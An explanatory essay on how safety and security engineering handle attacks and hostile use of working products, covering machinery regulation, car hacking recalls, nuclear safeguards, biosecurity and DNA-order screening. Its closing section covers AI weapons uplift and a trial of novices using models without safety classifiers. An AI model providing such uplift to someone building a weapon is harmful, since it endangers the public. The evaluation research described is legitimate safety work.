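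Ladkin would object that nobody can know the 1 in 100 figure. The tree is still useful without it, because the team can calculate how high the figure must be for attacks to contribute more than faults. They do so whenever the yearly chance of somebody disabling the shutdown system is above about 1 in 5,600. Engineers may be able to agree that the true chance is higher than that, even if they cannot agree on what it is. A more serious problem, which StJohn-Green and Wetherill point out, is that nobody can show an attack tree to be complete, because it depends on the imagination of the people who draw it up and on their detailed knowledge of the system's flaws.

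### Does joint analysis find more hazards?

Hänninen and colleagues added security threats to the procedure in IEC 62061, a functional safety standard for machine control systems, and tried the extended procedure in a case study. They found hazards arising from security threats that a traditional safety analysis would have missed. This is useful evidence for considering attackers in safety analysis, but they compared their procedure only with a safety analysis, and a separate security team might have found the same hazards.

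Separate teams are likely to miss some hazards even when both do their work well, for two reasons. First, safety engineers discard events that they consider too unlikely to happen. If the security team starts from the finished hazard list, it checks whether an attacker could cause the listed events and never sees the discarded ones. StJohn-Green and Wetherill therefore recommend asking whether an adversary could make a seemingly implausible hazard realistic, and including cybersecurity experts in the meetings where engineers identify hazards. Second, conflicts such as the reactor's login belong to neither team's analysis.

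There is little evidence from actual projects. SESAME applied its framework to drones in a case study based on power station inspection and vineyard pest control. The analysts used public catalogues of software weaknesses and attack patterns to help build an attack tree for the drones. The case study was meant to demonstrate the framework, which is a weaker test than a comparison with separate teams. The researchers in both case studies were also testing their own methods.

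According to SESAME, Lyu and colleagues compared existing methods and found no algorithms for resolving conflicts between safety and security, no common measurement for the two, and no way to update the risk assessment as conditions change. Dobaj and colleagues combined SAHARA with two other methods and found that risk analysis leaves out things that investigators examine after real incidents, including the victim and the defences in place.

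Some researchers doubt that safety and security analyses should be merged. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) criticises methods that extend existing safety techniques, because they focus mainly on safety and discard much of the security information. It proposes that each team keep its own methods and meet the other at planned synchronisation points, similar to the cooperation in IEC's framework. For the reactor, any change to how operators log in could be a synchronisation point, and the safety team would then have learned of the delay.

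The case for some coordination between safety and security teams is strong, since a safety engineer can review a new password rule with little effort. The case for any particular joint method is much weaker, because it rests on small demonstrations and on arguments about what separate teams would probably overlook.

### Which attacks co-engineering covers

Joint engineering covers attacks that disable a product's protection, as the makers of the Triton malware intended, and attacks that create a hazard in the product, such as raising a robot's speed. In both cases, the safety team knows what could injure people, and the security team knows how an attacker could make it happen.

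The safety and security teams have less to share when an owner deliberately hits someone with an unaltered robot. A fence or a weaker motor might still protect the victim, but the security team has no break-in to analyse. When an employee stays late to mill gun parts, the safety team has little to offer, because the machine is no more dangerous than usual to the people around it.

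## How has product safety law come to cover attacks?

In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States because attackers could take control of them remotely. SecurityWeek reported that the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had shown on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee that an attacker could gain access through Uconnect, the car's connectivity system, and shut off the engine.

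Legally, this was an ordinary safety recall. The American road safety regulator's entry for *NHTSA Recall #15V461000* gives the subject as "Radio software security vulnerabilities". FCA's *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners of the related Jeep Grand Cherokee, says that "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists". The defect was the risk of unauthorised access, which could distract the driver and cause a crash without warning.

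Fiat Chrysler had reasons to resist that description. It said publicly that it had found no defect. It also said that nobody had ever remotely hacked one of its vehicles in the real world, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. The radios worked, nobody had been hurt, and any injury would have required a criminal attack. The recall went ahead anyway, based on a demonstration, with no record of past failures.

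The recall also went beyond blocking the researchers' method. The company said a repair to the mobile network had already made that hack impossible. According to the recall record, however, the repair might not protect every vehicle and did not address other ways to break in. Owners therefore still needed the software update.

The recall is good evidence that a security flaw can count as a safety defect before anyone exploits it, but weaker evidence of what a regulator can compel. Matthews (2015) reports in *Jeep Hack* that Fiat Chrysler acted under government pressure but made the formal decision itself, so no court had to decide whether a regulator could compel such a recall.

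### Foreseeable malice in the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union has since extended its machinery law to cover attacks. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Two passages in its Annex III, which contains the essential health and safety requirements, deal with attacks.

Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to design a machine so that connecting another device to it does not lead to a hazardous situation. Software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". Hardware that gives access to critical software needs the same protection. The machine must also collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software.

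The factory robot's speed limit is critical data, so the manufacturer has to protect it from an intruder as well as from an engineer's typing error. In 2018, ISO had included only the typing error in the safety assessment.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences, "including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The 2006 directive also required them to withstand external influences, but it did not mention malice.

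ISO had argued that an attack, being a crime, fell outside foreseeable misuse and therefore outside safety legislation. The regulation undermines that argument by combining "reasonably foreseeable" with "malicious". It treats some crimes as foreseeable and requires manufacturers to design for them. Like IEC 61508, it still keeps attacks separate from "misuse". But the regulation makes the remedy a condition of selling the machine, while IEC 61508 is voluntary and leaves the remedy to security standards.

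Control systems need to withstand malicious attempts only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". Under an explanatory recital, measures should be proportionate and "limited to the protection of the safety of the product", so other laws cover the theft of the robot's program if it endangers no one.

Neither passage explains how to decide which malicious attempts are foreseeable. A manufacturer could hardly claim that an intruder raising a robot's speed was unforeseeable, since ISO's 2018 report described such an attack. It is harder to say whether an attack through a newly discovered flaw in a widely used chip is foreseeable. The European Commission plans to publish a guide to the regulation by January 2027, and one of the five groups working on it is dealing with corruption, according to KAN Brief's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (2025), an article by specialists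 at two German workplace safety institutes.

### EN 50742 and its security levels

CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, is writing EN 50742 to explain to manufacturers what "adequately protected" means in practice. It circulated a draft in December 2025 and took comments until 27 February 2026. A final draft had gone to the national standards bodies for a formal vote by October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software. This section describes the December draft, and the final text may differ.

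The draft covers hardware that can transmit signals or data, along with software and data, wherever these could affect a machine's safety. A connection can be a network cable, a Wi-Fi link, a card reader or the wires of the power supply. The draft excludes machines that cannot be connected, such as a simple drilling machine, and the external systems that a machine connects to. It also leaves out the role of the user, whereas IEC 62443 holds the owner ultimately accountable for security.

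The method builds on ISO 12100:

1. The designer carries out the ordinary risk assessment and identifies all the hazards.
2. The designer describes the machine's "security context", meaning the protection that its surroundings will provide, such as a trusted factory network.
3. A threat assessment identifies how somebody could use the machine's connections to undermine its protective measures.
4. The designer eliminates vulnerabilities where possible, mitigates others, for instance with a login, and tells the user how to deal with any that remain.
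5. Each safety function receives a safety-related security level, or SRSL, which determines the minimum protection it needs.

Countermeasures must not make the machine less safe. If encryption delays the signal that stops the robot, for example, the designer has to check that the arm still stops in time.

The table gives the four levels and some of their requirements.

| Level | When designers use it | Examples of required protection |
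|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | The safety system is completely isolated | Nothing extra |
| SRSL1 | Attack potential is low, or moderate if any injury would be reversible | Authenticate users and devices; check software at start-up |
| SRSL2 | Attack potential is moderate, or significant if any injury would be reversible | Also check software periodically and confirm that new software is authentic |
| SRSL3 | Attack potential is significant or critical, as with an internet connection | Identify each user and device uniquely; restrict changes by role; use cryptographic checks |

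Attack potential can depend on the attacker's capability, the window of opportunity and how exposed the machine is. One machine can have several levels. On the robot, for example, a gate interlock with no external interface could be SRSL0, while a speed limiter reachable from the internet would probably need SRSL3.

CENELEC says designers must ignore motive and how likely the machine is to become a target, because the probability of somebody trying to exploit a particular vulnerability "cannot be predicted". Ladkin made the same argument in 2017. Ignoring motive also gives designers a workable way to apply the regulation's word "foreseeable", because they can examine what an attacker could do without guessing whether anybody wants to do it.

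The draft doesn't keep to this consistently. It says that at moderate attack potential an attack "has a reasonable likelihood of occurring", and that at the top of the scale an attack is "almost guaranteed to occur". Both phrases refer to the likelihood of an attack, which CENELEC considers unpredictable. The committee probably means the likelihood that an attempt would succeed, since the rule for setting levels refers to successful exploitation, but a designer could easily read the phrases as a forecast of attacks.

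Manufacturers who already use IEC 62443 can follow its requirements instead. They must then meet selected requirements at security level 2 for authentication, use control, system integrity and availability, and at level 1 for restricted data flow and response to events. CENELEC requires nothing under the remaining foundational requirement, data confidentiality, which makes sense because the standard is concerned with injury.

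### Can an attack create a new hazard?

CENELEC states in the draft that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards". An intruder can disable a guard or push a machine outside its safe limits, but the machine's moving arm was already a hazard. This assumption is convenient because the designer can finish the list of hazards first and then protect the safety measures chosen to address them.

Whether an attack can add new hazards depends on how thoroughly the designer lists the existing ones. KAN Brief recommends analysing the dangers that a machine presents with no protective measures. If a robot's designer does this, the list will include an arm moving at full motor speed, and an intruder who removes the speed limit adds nothing to it. If the designer considers only normal speeds, the list may omit a metal part flying out of the gripper and over the fence, even though the hardware always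 posed that hazard. KAN Brief states the principle more carefully, as a requirement that corruption must not create new hazards.

The same article offers some evidence that the protective measures need defending. One of the two institutes examined a range of machine control systems and found that in many cases somebody could corrupt the emergency stop remotely "with surprising ease". The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

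It also points out that an attacker may reach many machines at once. One broken lift or petrol pump is a nuisance, and wear and tear would hardly ever stop all of them on the same day, but an attack could stop every lift with the same controller. CENELEC's levels apply to individual safety functions, and their descriptions do not mention how many machines share a weakness. A lift controller could therefore receive the same level whether it is used in one building or 50,000.

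### Attackers in the new ISO 12100

ISO is meanwhile revising ISO 12100, the basic machinery safety standard, partly to align it with the new regulation. ISO put the first draft to a vote between December 2024 and March 2025. A note in the draft on setting the limits of a machine excluded from the risk assessment any misuse that is "illegal or not readily predictable human behaviour", but added that "cybersecurity attacks with potential impacts to safety should be considered".

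ISO thus proposed covering one kind of crime as an exception and explicitly excluded the rest. The proposal would cover an intruder who changes a robot's speed limit, but not an owner who swings the robot's unaltered arm at someone.

The exclusion was also too broad. A factory manager who orders staff to run a machine with its guard removed may well be breaking workplace law, but designers can predict this kind of shortcut. Under the note's wording, they could ignore it because it is illegal. The Machinery Regulation has no such exception and requires manufacturers to consider "any reasonably foreseeable misuse". The standard's own definition, which the third draft keeps unchanged, has no such exception either and refers only to predictable behaviour.

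The first draft of the revised ISO 12100 received a negative vote at CEN, and the second failed at both ISO and CEN, according to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides that the company attributes to the French labour ministry. Voting on the second draft ended in December 2025. Cybersecurity was not the cause of these results.

One dispute was about guards for moving transmission parts, such as belts and gears. Another concerned "tolerable risk", a central term in Guide 51. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, European trade unions object to the term because the regulation refers to "residual risk", and they want the standard to match. The French authorities feared that manufacturers could use the idea of tolerable risk to justify reducing risk less than the law requires.

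According to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a third draft of ISO 12100 on 20 July 2026. The ballot would have run until about 12 October. The draft's scope includes "vulnerability to cyber threats and data corruption regarding their impact on safety". It defines cybersecurity as measures to protect a machine's control system against unauthorised access or attack that can result in a hazardous situation. This is much narrower than the usual meaning because it leaves out stolen data and lost production.

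According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, the new text requires designers to treat a cybersecurity breach as a possible trigger for hazardous events, though not as a hazard in itself. A new subclause lists general measures, such as controlling remote access, locking ports, isolating the machine from networks and recording events, and refers readers to EN 50742 for more. The annex of example hazards still has no entry for a hazardous event caused by a cyberattack, although one could have helped designers who use the annex as a checklist.

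These changes bring attackers into the main safety assessment, whereas in 2018 ISO reserved them for a separate one. The changes are still incomplete, because the note on breaches refers designers for details to ISO/TR 22100-4, the report that originally excluded attacks from machinery safety. Unless ISO revises that report too, designers will get conflicting guidance on whether the safety assessment should cover attacks.

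The Commission had asked for standards under the new regulation by 20 January 2026, and IBF Solutions concluded that only the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 would be available for that purpose. Because of the delay, manufacturers will probably have a legal duty to consider attackers before their basic risk assessment standard mentions them.

### Consumer products and connected products

Two other EU laws deal with attacks on a wider range of products. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, requires companies to consider cybersecurity when they assess whether a product is safe. For products that need it, this includes protection against malicious third parties who could affect their safety. A connected toy or a smart heater can therefore be unsafe because of a weak password.

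The Cyber Resilience Act focuses on vulnerabilities rather than injuries. Manufacturers of products with digital elements must avoid vulnerabilities, deal with those that come to light, and give people a way to report them. They must also keep a list of the software in each product, which makes it easier to find every product that contains a faulty component. A connected robot can fall under both this act and the Machinery Regulation, because the regulation allows for separate cybersecurity laws.

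KAN Brief explains the legislation as a response to market failure. Researchers report thousands of vulnerabilities every year, many users never hear of them, and manufacturers have had little incentive to pay for fixes. This is a good reason to involve safety authorities. A factory owner can see whether a robot has a fence but cannot easily inspect its software, and a bystander has no say in which robot the factory buys. An authority that can keep a product off the market gives the manufacturer a reason to act before anyone is hurt.

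One objection to giving safety authorities this job is that a single check before sale may soon be out of date, because security is what ISO calls a "moving target". The Jeep recall shows that authorities can also act after a sale, but a recall for every new vulnerability would be impractical. Another objection is that, as KAN Brief acknowledges, nobody has yet agreed on how much risk from attacks society should accept, or on practical tests. Authorities may therefore have to decide whether protection is adequate before there is a settled standard to judge it by.

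### Do the new rules cover hostile use?

The new rules clearly cover attacks on a product. It is much more doubtful that they apply to someone who uses a working product to cause harm, and the robot's owner is a useful test case.

If the owner alters the robot's safety software to make the arm more dangerous, section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation applies, because it requires protection against intentional corruption and does not limit this to corruption by outsiders. If an operator raises the speed limit, section 1.2.1 applies, because it requires a control system that does not let operators change settings in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. The regulation therefore covers some insiders whom a narrow definition of "attack" would miss.

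Neither provision covers an owner who leaves the software alone and swings the machine's arm at someone, because this involves no corruption and no forbidden change of settings. The owner is also not a "third party" in the ordinary sense, which suggests someone other than the manufacturer and the machine's user.

An older sentence in section 1.1.2 could apply more broadly. It requires manufacturers to design machinery "to prevent abnormal use if such use would engender a risk". Hitting a person with a robot is certainly abnormal use, and the sentence does not mention motive. The principles in section 1.1.2 also apply in all cases, whereas most of the essential requirements depend on what was foreseeable.

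Even so, the sentence is probably not meant literally. The 2006 directive used almost the same words, and ISO read it as excluding criminal acts. The surrounding text is about foreseeable misuse and instructions that warn users against mistakes known from experience. A literal reading would also make a manufacturer responsible for preventing every assault with a chainsaw, which is impossible if the chainsaw can still cut.

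Other requirements in the regulation also assume a well-meaning user. A control that can create a hazard must work only through "a deliberate action", which prevents accidents when somebody leans on a button but does not stop a person from pressing it to hurt someone. The operator must also be able to check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, but a malicious operator could use the same view to time an attack. Alternatively, the manufacturer may install a system that prevents the machine from starting while anyone is in the zone. This would protect a victim whatever the operator intended, but the regulation does not require it if the operator has a clear view.

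The regulation applies less clearly to the employee who mills gun parts after hours. Section 1.1.3 says that "products used or created during" a machine's use must not endanger people, and a gun part is such a product. But the section's only specific example is the risk from fluids, which suggests that it is about dangers such as leaks and fumes around the machine. If it covered every harmful object that a buyer might make, nobody could lawfully sell a general-purpose milling machine. The regulation also excludes firearms themselves, which have their own EU directive.

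## Who covers a working product whose user means harm?

When an owner uses an unaltered robot to injure someone, most safety standards don't apply because the act is malicious, and most security standards don't apply because nobody has broken into anything. This gap exists partly because engineers use two different tests to tell safety from security, and the tests give different results for a working product whose user means harm.

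### Intent and direction

IEC's security guide defines security by whether the threat is hostile, while its dictionary goes by whether the product endangers its surroundings or the surroundings endanger the product. In *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, Bieder and Pettersen Gould find much the same split among academic definitions, some of which go by intent and others by the direction of the harm. Some authors combine the two tests, or add a system's ability not to harm itself.

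These differences cause trouble when people from several industries work on one project. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions of "safety" and "security" and built a framework to make their hidden differences explicit. They used it to compare definitions from power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. They argue that clearing up such ambiguities early in a design saves time and reduces the chance of leaving a risk uncovered.

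The table applies both tests to the factory robot.

| | Accidental cause | Malicious cause |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot harms its surroundings** | A worker reaches past the guard to free a jammed part, and the arm hits the worker | The owner swings the unaltered arm at someone |
| **The surroundings harm the robot** | Lightning strikes the control cabinet | An intruder raises the speed limits |

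Both tests classify the worker's injury as a safety matter and the intruder's tampering as a security matter. They give different results for the other two events. The owner's assault is a safety matter by direction but a security matter by intent, and the reverse is true of the lightning strike.

If the faster arm then hits a technician, the intruder's attack moves into the top row, and both groups of engineers have a reason to act. The owner's assault is in the top row throughout, because nothing happens to the robot.

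Lightning is less of a problem than it appears in the table because other engineers already deal with it, while no comparable discipline covers hostile use. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) describes a tradition called dependability, which aims at systems that people can justifiably rely on. Engineers in that tradition count electromagnetic disturbances among the faults a system may have to tolerate.

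### How the gap opens

Either test alone would assign the owner's assault to somebody, but applying both at once leaves it unassigned. A writer can easily apply both without noticing.

Kriaa (2016), in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, first defines safety and security by the origin of the risk. Accidental risks belong to safety and malicious ones to security, and in both cases the thesis deals with serious harm to the system's surroundings. By that definition, the owner's assault is a security matter. Later, when comparing the two fields, Kriaa describes safety as concerning how a system may harm its environment through failure or accident, and security as concerning how attacks affect the system's assets and operation. The assault fits neither description, because there was no failure or accident and the robot was not harmed. This inconsistency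 doesn't affect Kriaa's own work, which is about cyberattacks on industrial control systems, but it would matter a good deal in the scope clause of a standard.

Something similar happens in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), which proposes separate Chinese words for safety and security. Zhao finds the direction of harm illuminating but not a complete definition. In the fuller account, safety deals with dangers such as failures, performance limits and foreseeable misuse, rather than an attacker who has goals and can learn. Security protects systems, data, assets, services and tasks from threats, which can include abuse and insiders. That list of things to protect does not include the person whom the robot's owner hits.

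Intent is a doubtful way to separate safety from security. Jore (2019), in *The conceptual and scientific demarcation of security in contrast to safety*, observes that academic definitions often rely on it and questions whether they should. Safety standards already cover many intentional acts, such as tying back the switch on the robot's gate. Narrowing the test to an intention to *harm* would exclude those acts, but the engineer would then need to know the user's motive, and the same command to the robot arm could be a mistake, a stupid joke or an assault.

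### Harm that a product is enough to cause

Burns, McDermid and Dobson (1992) tried to define safety and security without mentioning intent. In their definitions, as quoted in *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a service is safety-critical if its behaviour could be enough to cause "absolute harm" to resources for which the enterprise operating it is responsible. It is security-critical if its behaviour could cause "relative harm, but never sufficient to cause absolute harm". Gleirscher and Kugele take this as a difference in the degree of harm. On that reading, a service that could kill someone is safety-critical, and one that could only leak a company's designs is probably security-critical.

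The definition of "safety-critical" depends on what the behaviour could do, not on whether a part failed or who gave the command. The robot is therefore safety-critical whether a careless worker, an intruder or a violent owner is controlling it.

The definition has some odd consequences, though. The two labels exclude each other, so a robot that can kill cannot be security-critical, even if anyone on the internet can reach its controller. The definition also classifies services rather than events. An engineer can use it to establish that the robot is dangerous, which was already clear, but not to decide who should worry about the owner. Finally, it covers only resources for which the enterprise is responsible, which presumably include the robot operator's colleagues but less clearly include a stranger in the street.

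The most useful word in the definition is "sufficient". Once the owner has given the command, the robot's arm is sufficient to break somebody's ribs. A milling machine that makes gun parts is not sufficient to shoot anyone, because somebody still has to assemble the gun, load it and fire it. The shooting therefore doesn't make the milling machine safety-critical, although its cutter might. It can hardly make the machine security-critical either, since a death is not a relative harm in any ordinary sense. So the definition separates hostile use in which the product itself does the injury from hostile use in which it only helps someone who does the injury later. The table of intent and direction puts both in the same box.

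Rushby defines accidents in safety engineering as *unplanned* events that cause death, injury, damage or environmental harm. The definition includes the word "unplanned" because engineers assess the safety of weapons, which are meant to destroy things. A missile causes an accident if it explodes in storage, but not if it hits its target as intended.

Defining an accident as an unplanned event works for missiles because the designer, the buyer and the user all have the same plan. In the robot case, the owner planned the injury, but the manufacturer and the victim did not. The definition does not specify whose plan counts, and Rushby did not need to choose. If the user's plan counts, no assault with any tool can be an accident, but if the manufacturer's plan counts, the assault is an unplanned event like any other.

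Weapons designers, at least, treat who may use the product as part of the design, though they can get it badly wrong. Rushby mentions a release system for certain weapons that required many independent cryptographic codes. Its analysts concluded that the chance of an inadvertent authorisation was below 2<sup>-429</sup>, which is effectively zero. They had missed a flaw in the program. If one particular hardware bit stuck at zero, every comparison would succeed whatever codes arrived.

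Engineers can describe hostile use in the basic vocabulary of safety and security. Gleirscher and Kugele suggest that the two fields share one principle, the protection of an asset from an undesired event caused by an agent. In safety, the assets are people, animals or the environment, and the agent is the system. In security, the asset is typically information, and the agent is an attacker. Hostile use combines a human victim with a human attacker, who uses the system to cause harm. They include "malicious or erroneous control inputs" among the hazards of a warehouse robot, and the owner's command to hit someone could reasonably count as a malicious input.

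### A car driven into a crowd

Suppose a driver steers an ordinary car into a crowd at a street market. The steering works, the software is genuine, and the driver owns the car. The manufacturer followed all three main standards for road vehicles, whose scopes Zhao summarises.

| Standard | What engineers look for | What they find here |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Nothing malfunctioned |
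| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction, from functional insufficiencies, performance limits or foreseeable misuse | The car performed well, and the standard excludes clear, deliberate violations of the intended use as "feature abuse" |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity risks throughout the vehicle's life | Nobody compromised an asset |

With small changes to the story, one of the standards would apply. If an intruder took over the car remotely and drove it into the crowd, it would be ISO/SAE 21434. If the driver was on the way to work and a sensor fault caused the car to accelerate into the crowd, it would be ISO 26262. The victims and their injuries could be identical in all three versions.

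Suppose the car has automatic emergency braking that recognises pedestrians. An engineer who follows ISO 21448 has to consider whether the system would recognise people in poor light or in a dense group. That work could save lives at the market, although the engineer did it with inattentive drivers in mind. But the manufacturer may also let any driver, including the attacker, override the brakes by pressing hard on the accelerator, because sensors make mistakes and a driver may need to get out of danger.

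Safety features can hinder attackers even when they were not designed to. In December 2016 a man drove a stolen lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed a dozen people. German media later reported that the lorry's automatic braking system had brought it to a stop, which probably prevented more deaths.

Gleirscher and Kugele discuss a related problem, in which a mobile robot can kill someone without any component failing if it lacks a function to stop early for moving obstacles. They leave open whether the missing function counts as a fault. If it does, a manufacturer whose vehicle cannot detect pedestrians has a safety problem regardless of who is driving. Because such a requirement would apply whatever the driver intends, it would cover some hostile use without any reference to malice in the standard. It would not cover much hostile use, since a car has to be able to move near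 people.

There is a respectable argument for leaving the rest out of product standards. Rushby points out that an air traffic control system can keep aircraft apart but cannot make pilots alert or skilful. Inattentive or unskilled pilots are a hazard of the larger air transport system, which trains and tests them. A driver's malice could likewise be treated as a hazard of the larger road system, because the police can stop a driver and a city can put steel bollards around a market, while a car manufacturer can do neither.

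The argument depends on someone in the larger system being assigned to deal with malicious users. Where the possible harm has been large enough, governments and industries have assigned someone, though they have chosen very different people.

### Aviation: screening the user

Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, writes that attacks such as those of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet "changed the game" for safety engineers. The two attacks have little in common technically, since Stuxnet interfered with a nuclear plant's equipment through its software, while the 2001 hijackers flew airliners that were working properly.

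The revised safety standards and new cybersecurity standards that Paul describes respond to Stuxnet, but they would not have stopped the hijackers, who did not need to hack anything.

The response to the hijackings came mostly from governments. Bieder and Pettersen Gould note that before 2001, regulation and management in civilian industries dealt much less with security threats than with major accidents. In November 2001 the United States passed an aviation security act, which led to the Transportation Security Administration. Its screeners try to stop dangerous people from getting near the controls, which is a different job from making the aircraft safer to fly. Airport security screeners and safety staff have different training and technology, and they work in completely different ways.

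Passenger screening does not protect against a pilot who means harm. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The reinforced cockpit door, which airlines had fitted after 2001 to keep hijackers out, worked as designed. European regulators later required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before employing them and to give them access to support programmes. The state and the airport are mainly responsible for looking for hostile users among passengers, while the employer is largely responsible for doing so among pilots.

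### Nuclear power: checking on the owner

The nuclear industry has a third category alongside safety and security, called safeguards. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and protecting people from radiation, and the plant's operator has the main responsibility for it. Nuclear security means preventing theft, sabotage and other malicious acts, and each state is responsible for it on its own territory. Safeguards exist because the state itself may misuse nuclear material.

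A nuclear reactor produces plutonium as it runs. A government can remove the used fuel, separate the plutonium and build a bomb with it. This can happen without an accident or an intruder, and the guards work for the government that wants the bomb. Even perfect safety and excellent security would not prevent it, and good security might help to hide it.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state keeps accounts of its material and declares them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors check these accounts with measurements, seals and cameras. They look for missing amounts large enough to matter for a weapon, and the agency sets that amount at 8 kg for plutonium. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking the material, but they aim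 to detect a diversion early enough for other countries to react. The prospect of detection is also supposed to deter governments from diverting material.

Under safeguards, the owner keeps the accounts, but an outsider checks them. This addresses the weakness that IEC 62443 has when the owner is the attacker.

The system has changed in response to failures. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on what its members sell and so makes suppliers partly responsible for preventing misuse. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and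 wider access in the countries that accept it.

Nuclear safeguards would be hard to copy for ordinary products. Plutonium is rare, measurable and kept at fairly few sites, and a bomb requires kilograms of it. Nobody could keep similar accounts for the steel that passes through every milling machine.

The terms also cause confusion. Kriaa mentions that "safety" and "security" mean different things to electrical engineers and to the nuclear community, and Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet traced the differences in sectors including nuclear power. An engineer who moves from the power grid to a reactor may well assume that "safeguards" means protective devices such as fences and interlocks, as it does in machinery safety.

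### Biology: one manager for both kinds of risk

A laboratory that stores a dangerous virus has to keep technicians from catching it, which biologists call biosafety, and keep visitors from stealing it, which they call biosecurity. ISO 35001, published in 2019, covers both in a single management system for laboratories and similar organisations. It grew out of a 2008 European agreement on laboratory biorisk.

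Biosafety in this sense deals with unintentional exposure and release, while biosecurity deals with loss, theft, misuse, diversion and deliberate release. Including misuse and diversion makes biosecurity broader than the usual definitions of an attack on a machine, because it also covers a scientist with a valid key who misuses a sample. The organisation's senior management is responsible for the whole system, so nobody can leave out a risk just because it belongs to the other department.

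Insiders can be a real danger. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist who had worked legitimately with anthrax for years at a US Army laboratory. The scientist died before any trial. The attacks did much to make laboratory biosecurity a subject of its own in the United States.

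Managing safety and security together is convenient because many precautions serve both. An accurate list of what is in the freezer helps after a spill and after a theft. Other precautions help one and harm the other, such as a sign on the door that warns cleaners about the virus but also helps a thief find it. A single manager can at least weigh both risks. However, ISO 35001 is voluntary and, like IEC 62443, relies on the organisation that runs the facility, so it offers little protection if the people in charge mean harm.

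Companies that make DNA to order have a different problem, because the harm would happen on somebody else's premises. A customer sends a genetic sequence online, and the company builds the molecule and mails it. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a private address in London, showing how little some suppliers checked.

Several large suppliers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members agree to compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and to check who the customer is. The US government published similar voluntary guidance in 2010. Both place the duty to screen on the supplier, even though the supplier never meets the victim and the product would work as ordered.

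A DNA company can screen orders because it sees each one before making the product and can refuse it. A company that rents out time on a milling machine is in nearly the same position, since it receives each design before cutting any metal. But a customer can evade screening by splitting a dangerous sequence between several suppliers or finding one that does not check. A vaccine researcher may also order the same sequence as someone who wants to start an epidemic.

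## How does weapons uplift from an AI model fit these categories?

A customer might make a weapon using molecules bought from a DNA company or answers bought from a company that runs an AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT. In both cases, the supplier never meets the victim, and the product does what the customer asked.

Weapons uplift is the amount by which access to an AI model increases a person's ability to make or use a weapon. A model that only repeats what is in a library book gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures what a non-expert gains "relative to public tools alone", such as an ordinary search engine.

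In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic instead judges how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of real operations that misused its Claude models. This is closer to what people worry about, but it has no control group, because nobody can watch the same attacker work without Claude.

### Trials in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that this did not show whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work they could not do without it.

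Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks: doing harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, answering difficult questions, or writing a plan that experts grade. They compare volunteers who can use an AI model with a similar group who cannot.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

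Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With nine successes in total, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this main result. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the model group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

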